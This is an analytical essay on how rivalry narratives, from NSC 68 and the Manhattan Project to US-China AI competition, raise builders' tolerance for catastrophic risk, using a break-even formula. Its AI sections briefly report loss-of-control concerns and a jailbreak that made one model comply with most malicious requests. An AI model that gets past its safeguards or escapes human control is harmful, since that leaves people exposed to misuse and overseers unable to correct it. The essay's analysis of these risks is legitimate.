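# How Civilisational Rivalry Narratives Shape Risk Tolerance Among Technology Builders

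## What a civilisational rivalry narrative is and how it could change risk judgements

A civilisational rivalry narrative is the claim that a society will lose its whole way of life, not just some interest of its state, if a named rival gets a technology first. Physicists who had fled Hitler's Europe urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. American officials later gave the Soviet Union as their reason for building the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles, and officials and executives now name China to explain their haste in developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. In each case, the builders' own programme could also do great harm, through an accident, through use in war, or by provoking the contest they feared. Builders' risk tolerance is the largest chance of such harm they will accept in order to continue their programme.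 Fear of a rival civilisation may raise that tolerance, and the fear is sometimes well founded.

### Competition, military threat and civilisation

A civilisational rivalry narrative claims that a rival's victory would end the losing side's values and institutions, and that the rival's nature rules out an honest bargain. In commercial rivalry, the losing company forfeits sales or goes bankrupt, and everyone else lives much as before. A plain military threat is more serious, because a hostile state may acquire a weapon it can use to strike or coerce, but the case for matching that weapon does not depend on what that state believes. Race framing is a looser term for describing the development of a technology as a contest with a winner, so that delay counts as loss. People apply it to consumer products such as phones as readily as to weapons.

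*NSC 68*, a secret US National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950, makes both a military case and a civilisational one. Officials from the State and Defense Departments wrote it some seven months after the first Soviet atomic test, with Paul Nitze directing the State Department's share of the work. It told President Truman that the issues involved "the fulfillment or destruction not only of this Republic but of civilization itself". It said that earlier powers had also sought hegemony, but that the Soviet Union held a "fanatic faith" opposed to America's own and wanted absolute authority over the rest of the world.

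NSC 68, a 1950 US strategy paper, shows how a civilisational framing can make a loss seem more serious than its military effects. It conceded that Czechoslovakia's material capabilities were already at Soviet disposal before the Communists took power there in 1948, so the takeover had changed little militarily. It still counted the fall of the country's institutions as the more damaging loss on "the intangible scale of values", and held that a defeat of free institutions anywhere was a defeat everywhere, which makes every such setback serious.

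The chapter on atomic weapons in NSC 68, the National Security Council paper, is a different kind of writing. NSC 68 estimated that within four years the Soviet Union could seriously damage vital American centres in a surprise attack. It argued that the risk of Soviet pressure or attack would rise greatly if the Soviets got a thermonuclear weapon (a hydrogen bomb) first, and that the Americans could for a time put more pressure on the Soviets if they got it first. Most of this would hold for any two hostile states with bombers. Neither half of the comparison includes harm from the weapon itself. NSC 68 favoured stockpiling the weapon if it proved feasible and useful, while admitting that too little was known to judge how anyone might use it in war.

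Both lines of reasoning appear in the discussion of arms control. The drafters thought that the United States would gain in the long run if both sides gave up atomic weapons, and they warned that two large arsenals facing each other might incite a war instead of deterring one. But they rejected an agreement for the time being, partly for practical reasons. Inspectors would need free access to all Soviet territory, Moscow had refused the United Nations plan, and a growing Soviet stockpile would be easier to hide. They also wrote that Americans must assume Soviet bad faith, and doubted that this could change unless the Soviet system did. People who believe that a rival's character rules out a bargain no longer see mutual restraint as an option, which leaves them to choose between building and stopping alone.

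Nitze was still defending this reading in 1993, in a lecture reprinted with the documents in *NSC-68* (Nitze and Drew, 1994). He said the contest had "an absolute ideological quality" that allowed no compromise on the Soviet side, and had not been over specific national interests. Two of the government's leading Soviet specialists, George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, had disagreed with him at the time. Bohlen held that Soviet leaders cared first about their power at home, second about their satellite states, and only third about spreading socialism. The three men disagreed about what the Soviet government wanted, a question that someone who accepts a civilisational narrative has settled in advance.

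The nearest modern counterpart to the 1950 paper is an AI strategy that resembles only half of it. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, issued the strategy on 9 January under the name of its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its operators intend. Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant something looser, but he explicitly told commanders to take more risk because of a race. He also ordered officials to weigh risks as if at war, deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and convene a monthly board with power to waive requirements not set by statute. But he described the rivals as "adversaries"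 and "the enemy" and named no civilisation, so the strategy joins race framing to a military threat.

The civilisational half appears in other speeches. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Munich audience in February that Americans and Europeans were "part of one civilization: Western civilization", and The Washington Times (2026) reported that he tied pride in that heritage to the West's ability to lead in AI and to build supply chains that do not rely on China. A good deal of talk about winning falls between these poles. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Asia Times quoted at its release, opens with a race for "global dominance" and a comparison with the space race. El Watan News' *ترامب* (2026) reported that by November 2026 President Trump was saying that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, which makes the stakes total but leaves unclear what the loser would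 lose.

Scholars often trace the term "civilisational" to Samuel Huntington, the political scientist who argued in 1993 that conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures, distinguished by religion, history and language, rather than between ideologies. Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a 2024 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, connected American talk of an AI arms race with China to Huntington's "clash of civilizations" and to an older racial fear of the Chinese. NSC-68, the 1950 US strategy paper drafted under Paul Nitze, expressed hope that the Soviet system would change and that the Russian people might become allies, so the emergency it described had a possible end. A rivalry between cultures or peoples has no obvious end, so people can use it to justify extra risk indefinitely.

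Concern about AI race rhetoric dates back to at least 2018, when Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both the race and talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. In February 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quoted the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to the military, telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China".

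### The break-even rule

A builder who believes that the programme is dangerous and that the rival is dangerous has two losses to compare. The break-even rule puts the comparison in one line:

**go ahead if r × C is smaller than Δq × D**

Here r is the chance that the programme causes a catastrophe, C is the loss if it does, and D is the loss if the rival prevails. Δq is how much lower the rival's chance of prevailing is if the builders carry on than if they stop. C and D must be in the same units, whether lives or something broader. Risk tolerance is then the value of r at which r × C equals Δq × D, which is Δq × D ÷ C.

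Under this rule, risk tolerance can rise without any new evidence about the technology's safety. Builders need only come to believe that defeat would be worse or that their programme does more to prevent it. A civilisational narrative first raises D, the harm they expect from defeat. Formal models of technology races include a parameter for this called enmity, which runs from 0, where a team considers a rival's victory no worse than its own, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as a disaster. In the rule, enmity is D divided by C.

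The main camps in the AI debate also disagree about specific terms of the rule. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power, because they think AI that does AI research would make a small lead permanent. For them D is enormous, and even a few months' delay may mean a large Δq. They also assume that the winner can keep control of its system, which makes r small. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" accept much of the same forecast but expect humans to lose control, so r and C are both large and the winner's nationality hardly matters. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to transform work without overturning the balance of power, which makes both C and D smaller. The first two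 camps disagree mainly about r, so a debate between them that covers only how bad a Chinese victory would be does not address their disagreement.

D is also the term people define least precisely. The Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that governments and companies are racing for AI supremacy without a clear vision of what winning would look like. Nobody can compare a loss with anything else if it has never been described, though it can still feel unlimited.

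Rivalry can reach a decision by several routes, and they do not all pass through D.

| Step in the influence | What it does in the rule |
|---|---|
| Stakes: defeat would end a way of life | Raises D |
| Estimate of the rival, including a "gap", a supposed rival lead in a weapon or capability | Usually raises Δq, because one's own effort seems to matter more; a hopeless gap would lower it |
| Replacement argument: our restraint changes little because the rival will build it anyway | Shrinks the share of r that builders count as their own doing |
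| Competitive pressure | Raises the real r, as teams drop tests to save time |
| Duty | Adds the shame of deserting to the cost of stopping |
| The firm's incentives, including an indemnity, a government's promise to pay for harm from a contractor's hazardous work | Moves part of C off the firm's books and puts revenue on the side of going ahead |
| Treatment of objectors | Lowers the estimate of r, when those who would report a higher one fall silent |

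Competitive pressure and the silencing of objectors can lead builders to take greater risks without changing their risk tolerance. Builders may keep the same limit but exceed it because the danger has grown or because nobody tells them how large it is. The Department of War's strategy bears on both the limit and the danger. In its sentence about moving fast, the department weighs delay against danger, and its orders about speed may increase the danger.

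The rule is a way of sorting arguments, and few builders have decided by anything so simple. It treats the choice as go or stop, but builders can also go more slowly, which may lower r a good deal and give up only a little Δq. It leaves out catastrophes that the rival's own programme might cause. It also ignores who bears C, which may fall on soldiers, people living near a plant or people in countries with no part in the contest.

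### The programmes

Five programmes supply most of the evidence. The Soviet one is there partly because the fear ran in both directions.

| Programme | Rival, as builders saw it | Dates that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime atomic bomb (United States, with Britain) | Nazi Germany | 1942: the US Army takes over the work. May 1945: Germany surrenders. July 1945: first test. August 1945: the United States bombs Japan |
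| Hydrogen bomb (United States) | Soviet Union | August 1949: first Soviet atomic test. January 1950: Truman orders accelerated work. November 1952: first full-scale American test |
| Long-range missiles (United States) | Soviet Union | 1957: the Soviet Union launches Sputnik. 1960: a "missile gap" becomes an election issue. 1961: satellite photographs reveal few Soviet missiles |
| Biological weapons (Soviet Union) | United States | 1969: the United States renounces such weapons. 1972: the Soviet Union signs the treaty banning them, then secretly expands its programme. 1979: anthrax escapes from a plant at Sverdlovsk |
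| Frontier AI (mainly United States) | China | 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and China announces a plan to lead in AI by 2030. 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model. January 2026: Hegseth's strategy |

### Stated and real motives

A builder who cites a rival may have wanted to build anyway, for money, curiosity or institutional standing, and a rival is a respectable reason to give. NSC-68 is an example. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State who commissioned it, later wrote that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top government so that the president's decision would stick. Nitze denied this, and told his 1993 audience that the drafters had set out to give the president a thorough assessment. Yet Nitze and Drew also print a remark Nitze made at a drafting meeting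 in March 1950, when he wanted "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". The paper stayed classified until 1975, but this doesn't show that it recorded private beliefs, since Acheson wanted to persuade officials. Nitze's later account is better evidence of his sincerity, because he held to it after the Soviet collapse, when he no longer had a budget to win.

The same doubt applies to AI. The AI Now Institute's *China in Global Tech Discourse* argues that talk of an arms race with China increasingly serves to justify the expansion of large technology companies and to deflect calls for restraint. Palantir's executive was speaking to investors, and a war with China would be good for his company's sales whether or not he believed what he said. Neither such statements alone nor evidence of company lobbying can show whether the speakers are sincere, because a firm can profit from a belief it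 honestly holds.

A better test is whether the programme changed when the rival did. If builders are responding to the rival, their effort should fall when the threat shrinks and rise when it grows. If the rival is mainly an excuse, the programme should continue regardless or change for unrelated reasons.

American policy in 1950 offers two such moments. On 31 January, Truman ordered faster work on the hydrogen bomb after advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build one. In the same directive, he asked for the review that became NSC-68. The language of NSC-68 therefore cannot have caused the decision, although it may have expressed what many officials already felt. The threat was also real. Nitze later learned that the Soviets had begun developing their own hydrogen bomb three months before Truman's order.

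Nitze privately estimated that the paper's recommendations would need about $40 billion a year, roughly three times the ceiling that the Secretary of Defense was defending. Truman received the finished text in April and sent it back with a request for costs. North Korea invaded the South in June. Truman approved the paper's conclusions in September and eventually endorsed a defence budget of $48.2 billion. Since the rival camp's behaviour had changed while the narrative stayed the same, the civilisational language does not seem to have been enough by itself to raise the budget. It may still have shaped how officials understood the invasion, because they already had a paper that described a defeat anywhere as a defeat everywhere.

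By contrast, work on the wartime atomic bomb continued after Germany surrendered. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a starker case, since it grew after the United States had given up its own. Neither fact proves that the rivalry was a pretext. The United States was still at war with Japan in the summer of 1945, and a government that believes its rival is deceitful by nature will see a renunciation as a trick. A strong enough narrative can therefore be hard to test, because the people who hold it do not accept that the rival has changed.

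## Weighing a catastrophe against defeat

To apply the break-even rule, builders need an estimate of the chance of disaster and some idea of how bad defeat would be, but they have seldom written down either. The wartime atomic bomb project is the famous exception. By one account, a senior physicist said how high the chance of destroying all life would have to be for him to stop the work, even with Nazi Germany as the rival.

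### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met a few theorists at Berkeley to discuss whether a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could heat deuterium (heavy hydrogen) enough to make its nuclei fuse. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy, and if each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the fire would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, who was there, remembered "great excitement" in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

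Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, who was on holiday by a lake in Michigan. Nautilus dates the trip to July 1943, but Bethe and *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) put the episode in 1942, which fits better because the worry arose at Berkeley before Los Alamos opened. Describing the meeting in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. He and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should make the bomb unless the theorists firmly concluded that it could not ignite the air or the sea, though work on it continued while the theorists calculated.

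Bethe did the first calculations and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", and he thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. Time's *The Work of Many Men* summarises Teller's later account, in which Konopinski proved that even the much larger hydrogen bomb, then called the "super", could not set fire to the atmosphere or the ocean. Just before the first test on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the air would burn, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash last longer than he expected and thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

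The reasoning survives in LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, a year after the test, and that stayed secret until the 1970s. It compares, at each temperature, the rate at which fusing nitrogen heats the air with the rate at which the air loses energy as X-rays. Electrons give off these X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. Where the loss is larger than the gain, the reaction dies out. The three men did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately chose values that favoured ignition. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough to touch, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most productive of the common reactions.

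They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It runs into the thousands at lower temperatures and shrinks as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

A margin of 1.6 is thin, but a bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. Fusion fragments travel about 57 metres through air before they give up their energy, so the heated ball of air would need a radius of at least 57 metres. By the report's calculation, heating it to the full temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, and only about a hundredth of a bomb's energy would go into heating the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Even so, the report ends by noting a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and describes further work as "highly desirable" because the experimental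 basis was poor.

Wiescher and Langanke, both nuclear physicists, give that last point more weight than most accounts do. Before the Trinity test nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their view the scientists could not strictly have ruled out ignition. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to take the measurements. Alexander Zucker, who worked on them, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters what the measurements were for. Fusion turned out to be less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

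### Three in a million

The figure for acceptable risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her text, which says that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan, paraphrasing the same article, gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Buck almost certainly wrote three in one million. H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist who revived the scare in 1975, also used that figure, as did Bethe in his rebuttal of Dudley.

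It is harder to know whether Compton ever said it. Philip Ball, the science writer who told the story for Nautilus, noticed that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, and wondered how much of the interview took place. In the memoir, Compton states his condition without giving odds. Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

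Bethe is a much more reliable source on nitrogen than on Compton's thinking. By Bethe's own account, Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying. Bethe's wording also grew firmer over the years. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". He and Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst, disagree about Fermi. Bethe said Fermi dismissed the idea from the start, but according to a passage from Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* reproduced on the blog Future and Cosmos (2018), Fermi refused to accept that ignition was impossible.

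Most of the story does not depend on the three-in-a-million figure. The theorists took the danger seriously enough to check it, Compton remembered judging extinction worse than Nazi rule, and later physics showed that the danger was never real. The figure rests on one magazine article and should be treated with caution. Nobody has produced a wartime document that gives a probability. LA-602 gives a ratio of energies, and a safety factor of 1.6 does not translate into any particular chance of disaster.

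Toby Ord's argument in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) implies that even a sincere figure of three in a million would have been too confident. Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies extinction risks, points out that secrecy kept outside reviewers away from the calculation, and that the people checking it wanted the bomb. He compares it with the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which Los Alamos scientists predicted five megatons and got three times that because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord thinks a calculation that the world depends on should have less than a 1% chance of a major error, and Castle Bravo suggests that this group could not guarantee that.

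To put his objection in figures, suppose the theorists had a 1% chance of having overlooked something, and that the danger in that case was one in a thousand. That possibility alone would add ten in a million to the risk, more than three times the limit that Buck reported. Castle Bravo is an imperfect guide, though, because an error would have had to overcome two barriers at once. A threefold error in the energy from fusion would have eliminated the margin of 1.6, but it would not have supplied the missing thousand tonnes of fissioned material.

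Compton's framing of the choice is also odd because, as Ord notes, if Teller had been right, a German test would have burned the air just as an American one would. Accepting Nazi rule would therefore have saved mankind only if the Germans never set off a bomb themselves. They had largely given up on building one by 1942, but Compton did not know this. The Germans had a similar scare. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and getting no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the possibility. But according to Nautilus, the Germans abandoned the project because their scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

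### Putting numbers in the rule

Take Buck's figure at face value for a moment. The break-even rule can be turned around to show how bad a person who sets that limit must think defeat would be. Someone has to supply Δq, the amount by which the American bomb lowered the chance of a Nazi victory, and 0.1, or ten percentage points, will do as a round guess. Then:

**0.000003 = 0.1 × D ÷ C, so D ÷ C = 0.00003**

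The limit therefore implies that a Nazi victory would be 3/100,000 as bad as extinction. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that fraction is some 70,000 lives. Nobody in the Manhattan Project thought a Nazi victory would be only as bad as losing 70,000 lives, in a war that killed at least 60 million people. So if Compton did set the limit, either he was not weighing the two losses as the rule does, or he was counting all the generations who would never be born, which makes C vastly larger than the 1945 population. If C is a thousand times that population, D is about 70 million lives, which is at least plausible.

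Someone who considers defeat half as bad as extinction, with the same Δq, can accept a risk of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. That is nearly 17,000 times Buck's figure for the same bomb.

| How bad defeat is, as a share of extinction | Risk tolerated if Δq is 0.1 | Risk tolerated if Δq is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/100,000 | 3 in a million | 3 in ten million |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1/2 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Equal to extinction | 10% | 1% |

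The last row shows the largest risk the rule permits, which is Δq, unless defeat is worse than extinction. A builder who thinks the programme has a 10% chance of ending the human race, and continues anyway because of a rival, must believe both that the rival's victory would be about as bad as extinction and that the programme cuts the chance of that victory by at least ten percentage points. The second belief often gets less scrutiny than the first, although it matters just as much to the answer.

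These risks also add up when builders take them repeatedly. Five projects that each have a 5% chance of catastrophe carry a combined risk of about 23%, so a tolerance worked out for one bomb test is a poor guide for companies that train one model after another. Each new model would need to reduce the rival's chances further to justify its own risk, and a builder who credits the same ten-point reduction to all five models counts one benefit five times.

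### Russell and Hook

In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued about how bad defeat would be compared with catastrophe. Russell had told the American columnist Joseph Alsop that if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable agreement on disarmament, he would want the West to disarm alone, even if Communists came to dominate the world as a result. Hook, a former Marxist who had become a leading anti-Communist, attacked him in *The New Leader*, a magazine of the anti-Communist left, and the two traded replies there into the summer. "Better red than dead" became the popular shorthand for Russell's position.

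Russell openly disliked Soviet rule, but he argued that fanatical regimes mellow, as the Mongol empire did between Genghis Khan and his grandson Kublai, whereas extinction cannot be reversed. One can add an argument about consent that does not depend on any forecast about Communism. A nuclear war between the blocs would have killed people in India and Africa, and children everywhere, who had not agreed to die for the freedom of the West.

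Hook denied that the West had to choose between being red and being dead. If Soviet leaders knew that the West would surrender rather than fight, they would have every reason to threaten it, so Russell made defeat more likely by stating his preference publicly. If they believed that the West would fight, it might stay both free and alive. Hook also rejected the idea that survival outranks everything else, because people who will do anything to stay alive will end up betraying everyone. His side could later argue that a wholly Communist world would not have been safe, since Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons.

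The argument about resolve is strong where the danger is war, because an enemy's decision to attack depends partly on what it expects. It does not apply to accidents, since American courage would not have stopped burning nitrogen or an escaped germ. Hook's best point therefore bears on D and Δq, but not on r, the chance that the builders' own programme goes wrong. One reply to his point about values is that people may choose death over servitude for themselves, but a weapons programme makes that choice for everyone.

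Russell's own record shows how the answer can change with the size of C. Between 1945 and 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, he suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Critics called him a hypocrite when he later turned to disarmament. The rule would also predict this change if his opinion of the Soviet government stayed much the same while the harm a war would do grew enormously.

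### Can a defeat be undone?

History gives Russell some support. Nazi rule lasted twelve years and Soviet rule seventy-four, and most of the countries that lived under them govern themselves today. That recovery came too late for the people those regimes killed, and North Korea's government has held power since 1948. But extinction, unlike defeat, leaves no chance of recovery, and that difference should count for a great deal.

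Hook's successors can object to the evidence because every tyranny that fell had outside rivals. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi state, and Soviet citizens could compare their lives with those of people in richer neighbouring countries. A regime that ruled the whole world would face neither pressure. No such regime has ever existed, so we can only guess how long one would last.

The guess greatly affects the result. Suppose that each year under such a regime is half as bad as a year in which no humans exist, and that humanity could otherwise expect another 10,000 years. If the regime lasts a century, D is 0.5 × 100 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5% of extinction, and with Δq at 0.1 the acceptable risk under the rule is 0.05%. If the regime lasts forever, D is half of extinction and the acceptable risk is 5%. These inputs are invented, but they show that claiming defeat would be permanent can raise the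 acceptable risk a hundredfold, even if no one argues that the rival is crueller than before.

C also needs examining. Many disasters that a programme might cause fall well short of extinction, and a country can recover from a reactor fire or a failed missile test. When builders compare a permanent defeat with a repairable accident, the rule will nearly always favour going ahead, so its result depends heavily on which accident they have in mind.

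### Losing ranked above an accident

Statements about AI now routinely claim that defeat would be permanent. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a dictator who had it might never lose power. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War favoured speed. In May, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a policy paper called *2028*. In September Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, said that a lost lead in AI might be impossible to recover.

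None of these arguments rests on a stated probability of an accident. They get by without one in different ways.

Andreessen didn't need to estimate r, because he regarded the idea that AI might decide to kill people as a category error. If r is zero, any fear of China is enough to justify developing AI at full speed. Readers can dispute that premise, but the conclusion follows from it.

Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously. He thought researchers could probably solve the problem, that a rushed effort might fail, and that a comfortable American lead would give them time to be careful. But he set no level of danger at which the United States should stop, so it's unclear whether he would have accepted a 1% risk or a 20% risk. Hegseth's strategy is the bluntest of the group, ranking delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" without estimating the size of either.

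Anthropic's paper gives figures for the size of a possible American lead and for carelessness at Chinese laboratories, but it does not estimate the chance that an American model, including Anthropic's own, causes a catastrophe. Anthropic says that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common trick for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

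Its claim is also more careful than the other four. It calls the prospect of Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI "among the greatest threats" to a good outcome, but does not rank it above an accident. It objects to the word "race", arguing that the contest has no finish line. It also argues that a neck-and-neck contest would itself push companies to release models without prudent testing, an effect the break-even rule tends to hide. If so, a wider lead lowers both r and the rival's chances, and the two sides of the rule no longer conflict.

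That works only if the leader uses some of the lead for safety. Anthropic describes the extra time as breathing room in which democracies could set rules, but doesn't say how many of the 12 to 24 months American companies should give up to testing, or what result would make them stop. The policies it asks for would also protect its own business from Chinese competitors that copy its models. But most of these policies slow the rival down rather than speed the builder up, so they could widen the lead without the shortcuts that Hegseth's order encourages.

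The paper gives a testable explanation of why defeat might last. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot other people, and those people sometimes refuse. AI that does the watching and enforcing could remove that limit. This is the best answer yet to Russell's confidence that tyrannies mellow, because it identifies what would stop them from mellowing. The paper's other examples of harm are less permanent. It warns that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws by itself, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. That would be a serious loss, but a country could repair it.

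*The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column (Thiessen, 2026), draws on podcast remarks in which Brose made the dominance doctrine's case for a permanent lead. In his version, the lead would be permanent because of the technology, not the regime. Thiessen contrasts this with the Cold War, when the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by making more missiles. Brose wants to be "as careful about it as humanly possible" but adds that "we cannot slow down". When being careful takes time, the two aims conflict, and the second rules out slowing down, however high the estimate of r. Brose's company, Anduril, sells autonomous weapons, so he has a commercial interest in this view, as does Palantir's executive.

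The record up to 2026 weighs against the idea that a country behind in AI cannot catch up. Anthropic estimates the American lead at several months at least, despite China's severe shortage of chips, and complains that Chinese laboratories keep up by training on the outputs of American models and renting American chips abroad. This may change as AI takes over more of the research, as both Anthropic and Brose expect it to. But if leads do start to compound, the consequences for safety depend on who is ahead and by how much. A month's delay could decide the race between two countries that were level, but a country already well ahead could stop for a month and lose very little, and on Brose's own theory its rival would still be unable to catch up.

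## Estimating how far ahead the rival is

A programme can lower a rival's chance of prevailing only if the rival had a real chance. If Germany had a one in ten chance of winning the Second World War with an atomic bomb, then Δq for the American bomb was at most ten percentage points. If it had a one in a thousand chance, Δq was at most a tenth of a point, and the risk worth taking under the break-even rule was a hundred times smaller. Builders rarely know which figure is closer, so they depend on estimates. The forecasts behind two American build-ups were too high, one by a factor of about five and the other by a factor of more than a hundred.

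### The German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and physicists in other countries soon realised that this might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, assumed that Germany would use its head start. He helped draft the letter of warning to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP.

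By then Germany had dropped out of the race for the bomb. In June 1942 Speer and the physicists estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the same metal and workers. Small-scale research continued, but Heisenberg's group never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. American investigators following the Allied armies learned only in late 1944, from captured papers, that Germany had no crash programme. The Manhattan Project had been racing against one for more than two years. The false impression outlived the war, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), published in the CIA's own journal, still described Heisenberg as "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans caught him.

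Szilard's estimate was reasonable in 1939, when Germany had the discoverers of fission, first-rate physicists and, after it occupied Czechoslovakia, a uranium mine. Three years later it was wrong, and the project had no routine for finding that out.

### Bombers and missiles

Between 1955 and 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could reach the United States. It never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, who worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s, blames the error on thin information and wrong assumptions about how many bombers Soviet planners would think they needed. He also records a 1954 forecast that the Soviets would have 850 tankers by 1959, made when their air force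 had never refuelled a plane in the air. They acquired about 70.

The "bomber gap" became a public scandal. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, mainly to build B-52 bombers faster. By 1958 CIA analysts had shown that the gap was exaggerated, using photographs of Soviet aircraft factories taken from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach.

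By that time a "missile gap" had taken its place. Between 1954 and March 1957 the agencies had forecast that the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then, in August 1957, the Soviet Union tested such a missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. Analysts threw out their good forecast in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction". His figures for the next four years show how far off they were:

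| Date and source of forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected | Soviet ICBMs deployed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957, joint estimate | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960, joint estimate | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | No more than 209 |
| December 1960, Air Force | Up to 950 by mid-1964 | No more than 209 |
| June 1961, joint estimate | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | No more than 209 |
| June 1961, Air Force | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Reached that number in 1971 |

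The agencies behind the joint figures disagreed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), prepared that May for a senior CIA official, lists the forecasts each agency had made a year earlier for mid-1961: 200 missiles on launchers from the Air Force, 150 from the CIA and 50 from the Army and Navy.

The correction came in September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the territory where missiles were most likely to be. Early that month Cabell (1961), then acting director of the CIA, told the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that the current estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". The figures he had from different agencies ranged from "a few" to 125. The new joint estimate of 21 September, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961),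 gave 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

Officials in September 1961 knew only that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs, but that was enough to show that any missile gap favoured the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, who was then analysing nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, counted about forty American ICBMs at the time. He recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* that the estimate that ended the missile gap put the Soviet total at four, and others have repeated him. The estimate did not contain that figure, which Garthoff gives with hindsight.

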